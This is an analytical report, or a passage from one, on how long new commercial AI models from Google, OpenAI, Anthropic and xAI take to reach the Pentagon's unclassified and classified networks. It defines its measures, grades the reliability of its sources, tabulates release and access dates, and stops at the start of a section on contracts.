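The measured delay depends on which models are counted. Anyone who chooses them after seeing which ones reached the military can produce almost any median. A fair rule is to include every new version that the four main companies sell to the general public, with the small, cheap models in a separate group. Otherwise, a company that releases a minor update every month and sends each one straight to the Pentagon would make the whole military look fast.

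### Secrecy and uncertain dates

Mission use usually becomes public through a leak, a court case or a speech, sometimes long afterward. Doctors have a similar problem when an exam three months after surgery shows that a cancer has returned, because they know only that it came back at some point in those three months.

Suppose Heron 3 reaches the SIPRNet on August 15, and on January 10 a newspaper reports that officers used it in an operation on December 1. The mission lag is at most 275 days, counted to the operation and not to the article. If nobody could use it for secret work before August 15, the lag is at least 167 days. The entry should be "167 to 275 days" and not the midpoint, because Charniga and colleagues warn that using the midpoint of an uncertain interval can bias the result.

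The Kaplan-Meier method works for GenAI.mil because millions of people would notice a new model there. It does not work for missions, because counting every unreported model as still waiting would make the lags look too long. The models that reporters write about are probably the ones the military adopted most eagerly, which would make the lags look too short. Mission lags are therefore safer to report case by case, as upper limits, than to average.

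### Who gains from a fast number

GenAI.mil is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in Hegseth's strategy. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he promised that the CDAO would define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for these projects within 30 days and report at least monthly. The CDAO also runs GenAI.mil, so it designs the measure of its own speed. The strategy ties future funding mainly to measures of usage and mission impact, and makes delivery within 30 days a main criterion for buying models, so vendors also benefit from looking fast.

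This affects which dates officials and vendors choose to publish, though it doesn't mean that they lie. On the day ChatGPT finally joined GenAI.mil, an official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". In the CNAS essay, Joshua Marcuse, Google Public Sector's director of defense strategy, celebrates the 54 days between the order to build GenAI.mil and its launch. That is impressive for a government website, but it doesn't measure how old the Gemini models on it were. Writing in August 2026, Marcuse also put the launch "roughly six months ago", when it was eight, so even an insider's loose phrase is a poor way to date an event.

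Reformers, by contrast, may overstate the delay. Courtney gives the three-to-six-month figure while arguing for a new certification process, and long waits help his case. Dates are more trustworthy when they reflect badly on the person who gives them.

The grades below apply to each date, not to the publisher. A Google employee's account is not independent just because a think tank published it, and two outlets that rewrite the same press release count as one source.

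| Grade | Evidence for the date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whoever runs the network or sells the model dates the event, and separate reporting supports it | ChatGPT Mil's launch on 31 August 2026, which the Pentagon announced and a person at OpenAI also described to Vincent |
| B | One party with direct knowledge gives a date, without separate support | Gemini 3.5 Flash's same-day arrival, from Marcuse |
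| C | Reporters rely only on unnamed people, or the evidence gives only a limit | ChatGPT Mil's IL5 clearance, no later than 31 August 2026 |
| D | A plan, forecast or contract | The "early July" launch in Kelley and Konkel |

A grade D date is never used as the end point of a lag. Each lag takes the grade of the weaker of its two dates, so a perfect release date and a grade C mission date give a grade C mission lag.

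### The record

Each model needs one row for every network it might reach. The Heron rows show how to fill in the form, and the last row is blank.

| Model | Network | Release | Availability | Accreditation | Mission use | Source grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 3 | NIPRNet, IL5 | March 1 | April 20 (everyone: June 1) | March 28 | None reported | Release A, availability A, accreditation B |
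| Heron 3 | SIPRNet, IL6 | March 1 | August 15 | August 1 | By December 1 | Release A, availability B, accreditation B, mission use C |
| | | | | | | |

The record should give the reason for each empty cell. "Waiting" means the model could still arrive, and it needs the date of the last check, which sets the length of the wait in a Kaplan-Meier estimate. "Excluded" means a ban or a failed negotiation has stopped the model, and "skipped" means a newer version came instead. For an empty mission cell, an outsider can write only "none reported".

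## How long do models take to reach the military's unclassified networks?

Where the wait is publicly known, new models have taken from zero days to about six months to reach the NIPRNet. OpenAI's models had the longest waits and Google's had shorter ones. Grok's wait is unknown because the Pentagon announced the product without a version number. All of these cases come from GenAI.mil, which opened only in December 2025. Some staff had other chatbots before then.

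### Chatbots before GenAI.mil

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. In June 2023 Microsoft announced that agencies could use GPT-4, then about three months old, through its government cloud. The service was for software developers and had no application that ordinary staff officers could log in to.

The Air Force's research laboratory opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for the NIPRNet, in June 2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT. The Army built a similar tool called CamoGPT and bought access to Ask Sage, a commercial service that lets customers choose among several companies' models. These launch dates show how long staff waited for a chatbot but not how old its model was.

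When Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, presented GenAI.mil, he said the department had "very little to show" in AI for the past five years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). He was introducing the replacement for the department's earlier AI efforts, so he had a reason to undersell them.

The replacement took over quickly. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to* reported that all but one of the military services had formally made GenAI.mil their main AI platform within about two months. The Air Force said it was phasing out its older AI systems. In June, the CDAO (2026) announced that it was also moving GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching defense policy documents, into the portal, starting with Gemini. The models on GenAI.mil are therefore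 now the ones that matter for most unclassified work.

### Fifty-four days to open a portal

Marcuse's figure of 54 days from the launch order to GenAI.mil's opening on 9 December 2025 puts the order at about 16 October. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) describes AI as having already reached every desktop in the Pentagon and at American installations around the world. But on the same day, Michael promised it to all 3 million people "by the end of this week". The first login was therefore on 9 December, and broad access probably began around 12 December.

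This was fast, but the 54 days don't include the time Google had spent getting its cloud approved. Google Cloud (2025) described its commercial cloud as already authorized at IL5, and the CDAO had signed a contract with Google that summer. The figure measures how quickly the department could put a website in front of an approved product.

Neither the department nor Google said which version of Gemini the portal used. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said only that personnel would get "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day". Businesses were then using both Gemini 3 Pro, released three weeks earlier, and the Gemini 2.5 models, public since the spring. The newest model on the portal was therefore either 21 days or about eight months old.

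On 27 April 2026 the Pentagon listed Gemini 3.0 Flash among the new models it was adding to its AI portal (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). Any Flash model on the portal before then was presumably from the 2.5 generation. Staff may have had Gemini 3 Pro by then, since the Pentagon would not have needed to announce a model that was already there.

### Gemini's first updates

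Google released Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December 2025, eight days after the portal opened, so its access lag was about 131 days. This is odd because a Google Cloud post about its public-sector work had listed the model as part of Gemini for Government, which the Pentagon was using, when Gemini 3 Flash was still Google's most recent release. Either the Pentagon's version of the product was months behind the one Google was advertising, or staff had the model earlier and the Pentagon was slow to say so. The first explanation seems likelier because the Pentagon called the model new.

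Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other model in the April announcement, was Google's most capable at the time. It launched on 19 February 2026, according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026), so the access lag was 67 days if it ended with the Pentagon's announcement. A few days before that announcement, Karen Dahut, who runs Google Public Sector, said defense users were getting the model "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

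Both figures may overstate the lag, because Nextgov also reports that the portal's users had already been using Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview for several weeks. Since a public preview counts as a release, a preview that ordinary staff can use for their work should count as availability. The lag might then be closer to a month, which would matter for the 30-day rule. But Nextgov gives neither the date the preview began nor the number of people who had access, so 67 days is best treated as an upper limit.

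### The same-day release

Google released its next model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on Tuesday, 19 May 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists the model as generally available from that day. Willison (2026) noted the same day in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that Google had skipped its usual preview stage, so it could not have shortened the measured lag by calling an earlier version a preview.

The Pentagon date is less certain because it comes from two people who work for Google, the model's vendor. Marcuse called the simultaneous release "an unprecedented event" in his CNAS essay. Jonathan Hudgins, a strategy and growth manager at Google Public Sector and a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserve, said the model became available at IL5 for 3 million users on the day it reached the public's phones. He is quoted in *GenAI.mil*, a sponsored article for AFCEA, an association of military communications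 professionals. Its writer adds that defense leaders also highlighted the milestone but quotes none of them on it.

Their account is probably true. Google uses software to separate defense data from other customers' data on the same infrastructure it uses for commercial customers, so it has less to install than a company that must equip a separate data center. More than a million people had used the portal by then, and any of them could have contradicted a false date. But "available" might mean that every user could select the model that Tuesday, or that Google had made it possible for the CDAO to turn it on. The zero-day lag keeps its grade of B until a dated notice to users turns up to settle the question.

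Marcuse told AFCEA that Google had gone from months behind, to weeks behind, to same-day release. The cases with known dates fit that description. Gemini 3 Flash took 131 days to arrive, Gemini 3.1 Pro took at most 67, and Gemini 3.5 Flash arrived on the day of its release. The two Flash models are the cleanest comparison. There is no similar evidence that a Pro model has arrived on its release day.

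### Grok was not live in December

The department announced its agreement with xAI on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after GenAI.mil opened. The following February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* described Grok as having been added to the portal "three days before Christmas", the same day the agreement was announced. That date would mean Grok had almost no wait.

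The Breaking Defense report was wrong. The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* is written in the future tense and gives a target of early 2026 for "initial deployment". *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026), published the same day as the Breaking Defense report, still described Grok as planned. The Department of War announced the launch on 31 August 2026, and the next day Lopez wrote for the Pentagon's news service that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini "yesterday". Grok may have had a limited trial before then, since Nextgov reported only that no "formal deployment" had been announced.

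The mistake is understandable. In its February announcement, OpenAI described itself as "joining the other frontier AI labs on GenAI.mil" when Google was the only lab with a model available to staff. The Pentagon's statement about xAI also ended with the phrase "newly IL5-certified capabilities", which makes the work sound finished.

If Grok really had IL5 approval in December, as that line suggests, then almost all of the 252 days between the announcement and the launch came after accreditation, and security approval did not cause the delay. But the line could equally be a loose description of what staff would eventually get. The August announcement confirms that Grok for Government had IL5 accreditation by then but gives no signing date, so the accreditation lag can't be calculated.

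Even if "early 2026" runs to the end of March, Grok was five months late. Its description had also changed. In December the department promised staff "real‑time global insights from the X platform", Musk's social network. The August announcement doesn't mention X and lists a choice of Auto, Fast and Expert modes, projects that persist between sessions and reusable "playbooks". None of these features identifies the model, and spokespeople for xAI and SpaceX did not respond when Vincent asked for comment. Grok therefore has a firm date of availability, but its access lag can't be calculated.

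### The model inside ChatGPT Mil

The 203 days from ChatGPT's announcement to its launch cover roughly all the work, since work on a version for controlled unclassified information began in February, according to Nextgov. The launch came seven to nine weeks after its early-July target.

The Pentagon did not say which model staff were getting. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Vincent that ChatGPT Mil was running "5.4 Terra" at launch and that staff would "soon" be able to use GPT-5.6 Terra. This comes from a single unnamed source, but the claim went against the company's interest because it made the new product look out of date on its first day.

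OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public on 9 July 2026, after staggering the rollout at the government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). ChatGPT Mil opened 53 days later with an older model, so that model's access lag was more than 53 days.

A better estimate requires knowing which model "5.4 Terra" is. Axios describes Terra as one of three versions of GPT-5.6, so Vincent's source may have applied the new name to an older model. If the model was the GPT-5.4 that OpenAI released on 5 March 2026, the access lag was 179 days. The lag would be longer for an earlier model and shorter for a smaller 5.4 model released later in the spring.

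Even the promised upgrade, GPT-5.6 Terra, was not OpenAI's best model. The person at OpenAI called it the company's "latest frontier model", but Axios describes it as a compromise between power and speed for everyday work. Terra may be the sensible choice for a portal with millions of potential users who mostly write memos and fill out forms, but a staff officer with a hard problem would have had a stronger OpenAI model at home than at work.

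The 179-day figure also understates the Pentagon's delay, since it applies to a model that OpenAI released after the partnership began. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, two days after GenAI.mil opened, but the portal apparently never offered it. NIPRNet users who wanted that model or a newer one from OpenAI had to wait 263 days for ChatGPT Mil.

### How old the models were

The table shows GenAI.mil's model age over its first year, based on the newest model with a known release date, which excludes Grok.

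| Date | Newest dated model | Model age |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | Gemini, version undisclosed | 21 days or about eight months |
| 27 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67 days |
| 18 May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88 days |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 days |
| 31 August 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 104 days |
| 5 December 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, if nothing newer has arrived | 200 days |

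The launch of ChatGPT Mil did not change this column because it brought the portal no closer to the newest public models. If its model dates from March, it was older than the Gemini model that staff had been using since May. ChatGPT gave people a second style of answer, and the defense official who spoke to Nextgov preferred it for text-based work. Grok might have brought the portal closer to the newest models if it contained a model from the summer.

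Results for individual companies look worse than the network-wide figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 193 days old on 31 August, and the public record shows no newer Pro model reaching the portal by then.

The last row of the table is the least certain. The day after the August launches, SecureWorld (2026) described Grok as the last "for now" of three frontier model launches. GPT-5.6 Terra was supposed to follow soon, but this report does not establish whether or when it did. If it arrived in the autumn and nothing newer came with it, the model age on 5 December would be 149 days instead of 200. An update to an existing product can also go unannounced, as the first Gemini version did, so the true age may be lower still.

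A newly released model can still have old knowledge. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so on its release day the model had no built-in knowledge of the previous sixteen months, for military and public users alike. Search fills some of that gap, and the Pentagon said in December that its version of Gemini checks answers against Google Search. ChatGPT Mil has what Vincent's source called an "Offline Search capability" that people can refresh with new information. The name suggests a stored collection of documents, which would be only as current as its last refresh.

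### The record so far

The table below applies the grading rules to each model or product on the portal.

| Model | Public release | On GenAI.mil | Access lag | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini at launch, version undisclosed | Unknown | 9 December 2025 | Unknown | Availability A |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 27 April 2026 | About 131 days | B |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | By 27 April 2026, earlier in preview | At most 67 days | C |
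| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 days | B |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Skipped | 263 days until a newer model | C |
| "GPT-5.4 Terra" in ChatGPT Mil | Probably 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | More than 53 days, probably 179 | C |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July 2026 | Promised "soon" on 31 August 2026 | Waiting at last check, after 53 days | Release A |
| Grok for Government, version undisclosed | Unknown | 31 August 2026 | Unknown | Availability A |

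Claude has no row because the Pentagon excluded it after the dispute with Anthropic.

Three dated Gemini models and one dated GPT model are too few for a useful median. The table also leaves out other models that Google and OpenAI released in this period, and all of xAI's. A complete list would probably contain more skipped models and make the typical wait look longer.

Every dated model on the portal arrived within about six months, which counts against the strong version of the claim, which predicts waits of two years or more. Google's updates came fast enough to suggest that most of the delay happens once, when a company first gets its product approved and connected. The later Gemini models could use the IL5 authorization that Google's cloud already had, so the record should list their accreditation as inherited. The second and third models from OpenAI and xAI will show whether those companies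 follow the same pattern, starting with GPT-5.6 Terra.

The public got ChatGPT in November 2022. The department as a whole got its first chatbot from a frontier company a little over three years later, and ChatGPT itself after three years and nine months. A defender of the strong version could argue for counting from that public release. This fairly measures how long the Pentagon took to offer everyone this kind of tool, and it would count as slow by any of the thresholds. But NIPRGPT and the Army's tools had reached some staff well before the whole department had access, and most of the three years passed before anyone gave the order to build GenAI.mil, which then took 54 days.

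## How long do models take to reach secret and top-secret networks?

In documented cases, frontier models have taken from 35 days to more than 14 months to reach a classified network. The fastest and slowest were both OpenAI models in clouds that Microsoft runs for secret and top-secret work. Claude was the Pentagon's main model on classified networks until 2026, but usable dates exist only for its first versions there. No public statement identifies the versions of Gemini, Grok or Claude Gov that ran on those networks.

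These dates are also harder to check than the ones for GenAI.mil. SIPRNet users can't publicly post screenshots of the network, so almost every date here comes from the company that sells the model or the cloud service.

### What "deployed on a classified network" can mean

Companies and officials say "deployed" about very different degrees of access.

| What has happened | Who can use the model | Example |
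|---|---|---|
| A company has installed a copy in an isolated cloud | Nobody, for real secrets, until an official accepts the risk | GPT-4 in May 2024 |
| Officials have authorized the cloud service | Any agency that buys the service and approves its own use | GPT-4o in January 2025 |
| An integrator has built the model into its software | People with accounts in that software | Claude in Palantir's platform from November 2024 |
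| The Pentagon is running a trial | A small group of chosen testers | Claude's rivals from March 2026 |
| The network offers the model to everyone | Anyone with an account on the network | No documented case for a frontier model |

The last row describes what GenAI.mil does on the NIPRNet. The nearest thing on the SIPRNet may be CamoGPT, which can process secret information there, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. But the Army built CamoGPT itself, so it has no public release date to count from.

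### GPT-4 without the internet

On 7 May 2024, Manson (2024) reported that Microsoft had set up GPT-4 with no internet connection so that American intelligence agencies could use it to analyze top-secret information. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 420 days before the report.

Later that May, Fortune (2024) reported that officials still had to accredit the product for work on classified networks. Analysts presumably could not give it classified information yet, so those 14 months (420 days) are only a minimum for the access lag.

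The approval took another eight months. On 16 January 2025, Microsoft announced in *Unlocking new possibilities* that agencies could use Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, for top-secret work. The authorization falls under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' policy for accepting the security risks of a computer system. An agency can connect a model to its own documents, and Microsoft promises that neither the questions nor the answers leave the top-secret cloud.

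That was 674 days after GPT-4's release, but DefenseScoop also reported that the model on offer by then was GPT-4o. OpenAI had released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so its access lag was 248 days. Agencies may never have used GPT-4 for approved top-secret work, since they had little reason to choose it once its successor was available.

A few weeks later, in early February 2025, DISA authorized the service at IL6, the level for secret data, according to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025). Phillips, a Microsoft vice president, did not publish this until 16 April, and the trade press reported it only after that, in Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). Using the announcement date as the approval date would overstate the accreditation lag by about ten weeks.

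Phillips also gives approval dates for lower levels, which suggest that secrecy itself added fairly little delay. DISA approved the service for IL4 and IL5, which cover sensitive unclassified data, in September 2024, about 18 months after GPT-4's release. Top-secret approval followed four months later, and IL6 (secret) about a month after that, roughly 23 months after release. Microsoft may have worked on several approvals at once, in which case these gaps understate the extra work that classified networks require. It is odd that top-secret approval came before secret, but different authorities control the two.

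### Claude through Palantir

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that U.S. intelligence and defense agencies would be able to use Claude within Palantir's data-analysis platform. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) describes it as a tool for finding patterns in large amounts of data and reviewing documents when time is short. The system held an IL6 rating and ran on Amazon's cloud, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

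According to TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024), the announcement covered the Claude 3 and 3.5 model families. Anthropic had released the first Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024, so their lag was 248 days, the same as GPT-4o's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model, had been public since 20 June, so its lag was 140 days. But Anthropic had released an upgraded version under the same name on 22 October. If Palantir offered that version, its lag was only 16 days.

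The end date is also slightly uncertain. OODA Loop reported that Claude had reached Palantir's platform earlier that month and that customers could now use it at IL6, while Axios wrote that it "will be available" there. A gap of a few days would hardly matter, but outsiders don't know when an officer with a secret clearance first used it.

Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) calls Anthropic the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Microsoft had installed GPT-4 six months before the Palantir announcement, but that copy served the intelligence agencies and still lacked accreditation.

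### Claude Gov

On 5 June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers only. It restricted access to people who work in classified environments, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025). A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that it could run at the top-secret level (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

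Claude Gov behaves differently from the public Claude. Anthropic listed four changes:

- It refuses less often when a user gives it classified material. A public model has reason to be wary of a document stamped "secret", because on the open internet it is probably a leak.
- It understands intelligence and defense documents better.
- It is more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
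- It interprets cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysis.

Anthropic said these models went through the same safety testing as its others. It published no measurements of the improvements, so outsiders can't tell how large they are. The special version also makes it harder to compare analysts' access with the public's, because a high test score for public Claude may not carry over to the model analysts use.

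The announcement did not name the public model on which Claude Gov was based. Some agencies already had Claude Gov, as FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* also reported, so 5 June is only the latest possible arrival date. If it was based on Claude 4, released on 22 May, agencies waited at most 14 days. If it was based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February, they waited at most 101 days. The maximum wait would be longer for an older base model.

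When Anthropic announced its contract with the CDAO later that summer, it described Claude as "integrated into mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. It did not say how many people used Claude this way, but Maven users were probably a large share of them. The Pentagon came to depend so heavily on this one route that replacing it later took months.

### Google's cloud came before its model

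Google's first classified approval was for an air-gapped version of its cloud and did not involve a frontier model. Leigh Palmer, a Google vice president, announced it at a company conference, apparently in April 2024. The approval covered secret and top-secret work for the intelligence agencies but only top-secret work for the Defense Department. In *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, Palmer listed AI tools for reading scanned text, translating more than 200 languages and transcribing speech, but not Gemini.

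The Defense Department's IL6 authorization followed on 28 May 2025. Palmer (2025) said in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* that Gemini models were "available now at IL6 and TS" (top secret). Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* reports that agencies could use Gemini on this cloud to build AI agents for secret and top-secret work. Google also had a portable version, a computer in a rugged case that can work indefinitely without a connection, but Palmer listed only translation, transcription and text recognition for it.

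None of these statements gives a version of Gemini. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which Google last reviewed in April 2026, lists the services that the IL6 authorization covers. In the Chinese edition, the entries read "Gemini Pro" and "Gemini Flash" with no version numbers. This makes sense for a security authorization, since Google can presumably swap in a new Gemini without changing the list, but it leaves the access lag unknown.

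The Pentagon can also take many months to start using a model after it is authorized. Google was advertising Gemini for classified work eleven months before news broke in late April 2026 of a deal for the Pentagon to use it that way. Other agencies may have used it in the meantime.

### GPT-5.2 arrives in 35 days

Among models on classified networks, GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's clouds has the best-documented dates. OpenAI released it on 11 December 2025, and Microsoft (2025) offered it to commercial customers the same day. On 15 January 2026, Microsoft announced that the model was available in its air-gapped secret and top-secret clouds (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*, 2026). The access lag was 35 days, five more than the 30-day rule allows.

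Existing authorizations and new hardware probably helped. The service was already authorized, and Microsoft announced no new authorizations for GPT-5.2, so the record should list the model's accreditation as inherited. A week before the model's release, Microsoft had announced new NVIDIA H200 chips in both classified clouds. The company also said it had sped up the schedule in response to requests from government customers.

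A higher classification does not always mean a longer wait. People with access to Microsoft's top-secret cloud could have had GPT-5.2 almost eight months before users of the unclassified NIPRNet had any OpenAI model on GenAI.mil. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Microsoft only had to make the model available for agencies to buy, while the CDAO had to open ChatGPT Mil to millions of people.

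Microsoft's *Azure Government* blog announced no later model for the classified clouds between January and 9 September 2026. An analyst's roadmap in *Azure Government* (Sanfilippo, 2024), updated in August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 as a recent addition to those clouds. In September, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced that three versions of GPT-5.6 had reached the company's unclassified government cloud, 62 days after their public release. It did not mention the secret or top-secret clouds.

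### ChatGPT and Grok in 2026

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on classified use in late February 2026. The company said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it hadn't signed such a contract earlier because its safeguards and systems weren't ready. But Microsoft had already been selling OpenAI's models for classified work for more than a year. The new agreement added a deployment that OpenAI itself would oversee, using its own safety software and engineers with security clearances.

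The terms also limited OpenAI to providing the models through the cloud, not on edge devices, meaning computers in the field or on a weapon. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, so the deployment excluded one of the largest users of classified networks. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI was also not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

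Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that within days, in early March, the Pentagon started comparing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to see which ones 25 "power users" preferred. A trial like this doesn't count as access when measuring how long a model takes to reach secret and top-secret networks.

Accounts from the following months conflict. When the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies on 1 May, Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had already deployed tools from OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, for military scenarios. But Breaking Defense noted that the announcement gave no date for access. Both could be right if the earlier use was the trial or something similarly small.

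The clearest evidence of real access comes from 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael telling reporters that Maven's work had moved off Claude "months ago". He said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael led the switch, so he had reason to praise the result, but he is very unlikely to have made up the presence of ChatGPT and Grok, because thousands of people with clearance could check for them.

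He didn't say which versions he meant. If Maven had GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, the lag was at most 189 days. If it had GPT-5.6, the lag was at most 63 days. He might also have meant GPT-5.2, which was already in Microsoft's classified clouds. His remarks don't narrow down the Grok model, so they don't give a maximum for its lag.

Michael also said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". By then Azure OpenAI had held an IL6 authorization for more than a year and a half, and Phillips had named Palantir as an early adopter in both classified clouds. Michael's remark can't be true of every office, but it suggests that few defense staff were using the OpenAI and Google models their networks could already run. Many officers depended on whichever model Palantir had connected to Maven.

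### Did the waits get shorter?

The table lists each model or product claimed to have reached a classified network, and two OpenAI models that seem not to have reached Microsoft's.

| Model | Public release | Where | Arrival | Access lag | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Microsoft, top secret | Installed by 7 May 2024, not accredited | More than 420 days | C |
| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | Palantir, IL6 | 7 November 2024 | About 248 days | B |
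| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024, upgraded 22 October | Palantir, IL6 | 7 November 2024 | About 140 days, or 16 for the upgrade | B |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Microsoft, top secret | 16 January 2025 | 248 days | B |
| Gemini, version undisclosed | Unknown | Google, IL6 and top secret | By 28 May 2025 | Unknown | Availability C |
| Claude Gov, version undisclosed | Unknown | Classified networks, reportedly top secret | By 5 June 2025 | Unknown | Availability C |
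| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Microsoft, secret and top secret | Apparently skipped | 161 days until a newer model | C |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Microsoft, secret and top secret | 15 January 2026 | 35 days | B |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | Microsoft, secret and top secret | None announced by 9 September 2026 | Waiting at last check, after 188 days | C |
| ChatGPT, version undisclosed | Unknown | Maven | By 10 September 2026 | Unknown | Availability C |
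| Grok, version undisclosed | Unknown | Maven | By 10 September 2026 | Unknown | Availability C |

Among OpenAI models that reached Microsoft's classified clouds, the delay fell from more than 420 days to 248 and then 35. These figures leave out models that did not arrive, so they don't show that classified networks have almost caught up with public releases. GPT-5 was never announced for the classified clouds, and by September GPT-5.4 had already waited more than five times as long as GPT-5.2 did.

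Model age shows the same problem. If Microsoft added nothing to its top-secret cloud between the two announcements, the newest OpenAI model there was GPT-4o until 14 January 2026, when it was 611 days old. The next day, the newest model was 35 days old. By 9 September it was 272 days old, unless Microsoft had installed something newer without saying so, which is quite possible on a network that outsiders can't see. Over those two years, an agency would have had long stretches with an aging model and one very fast upgrade.

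The evidence from Claude is inconclusive. Its early lag of about 140 days was shorter than GPT-4o's, probably because Palantir already ran an accredited system and only had to add a model to it. It is unknown whether later versions arrived faster, and by late 2026 Claude was being phased out of these networks.

The first wait was long, and at least one later model arrived quickly through a service that officials had already approved. These cases are too few to establish a trend for classified networks as a whole, but they weigh against the idea that each new model must take years to reach them. The longest measured delay was the 674 days from GPT-4's release to the first top-secret authorization, about two months short of the two-year threshold. No later model with known dates has had a delay close to that long.

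### Testing before release

Some parts of the government get models before the public does, which makes the lag negative. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reported that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was holding back from general sale because of its hacking abilities. CISA, the civilian agency that defends federal networks, did not have access.

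CAISI, which isn't part of the military, tests models to find out what they can do and how someone might misuse them. Its staff don't use them to plan operations. Suppose CAISI starts testing the hypothetical Heron 4 three weeks before its release on June 1, and officers on the SIPRNet can log in on September 1. The testing lag is −21 days and the access lag is 92 days. Reporting only the testing lag would make it seem that the military got the model before the public, when its staff got it three months later. Early tests might shorten the wait for access if the officials who approve a network accept the results, but the two dates still belong in separate columns.

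The NSA is a harder case, because it belongs to the Defense Department and works with the kind of cyber tools that Mythos could improve. Breaking Defense wrote on 1 May 2026 that the agency was reportedly "using" the model, which could mean either a security test or an intelligence operation. If the NSA was using it for mission work, the lag would be negative, because Anthropic did not sell a model of the same class to the general public until it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, at least 39 days later. But the evidence is secondhand and doesn't describe the work, so the entry for mission use should stay "none reported".

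### GenAI.mil and classified networks

GenAI.mil had not reached a classified network by 5 December 2026, as far as the public record shows. Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network that the office wanted to modernize the portal "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7". He expected additional models within a few months but gave no date for IL6 or IL7.

When ChatGPT and Grok arrived in August, Vincent reported only IL5 clearance for them. Her September article still listed GenAI.mil among the unclassified tools. A small, unannounced pilot of a version for secret work could exist, but the Pentagon has publicized every other step of the portal's growth and would have little reason to hide this one. Until such a version opens, an officer can use a frontier model for secret work only if her command has bought a cloud service or can give her a Maven account.

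## What do the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies show?

A contract date is weak evidence of when military staff started using a model. OpenAI won its main Pentagon contract in June 2025, 441 days before ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil. Anthropic won a nearly identical contract in July 2025, eight months after Palantir started offering Claude for secret work. A company may sign a contract before its model is installed and approved, and staff may get the model through another company's contract.

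### Four awards of up to $200 million

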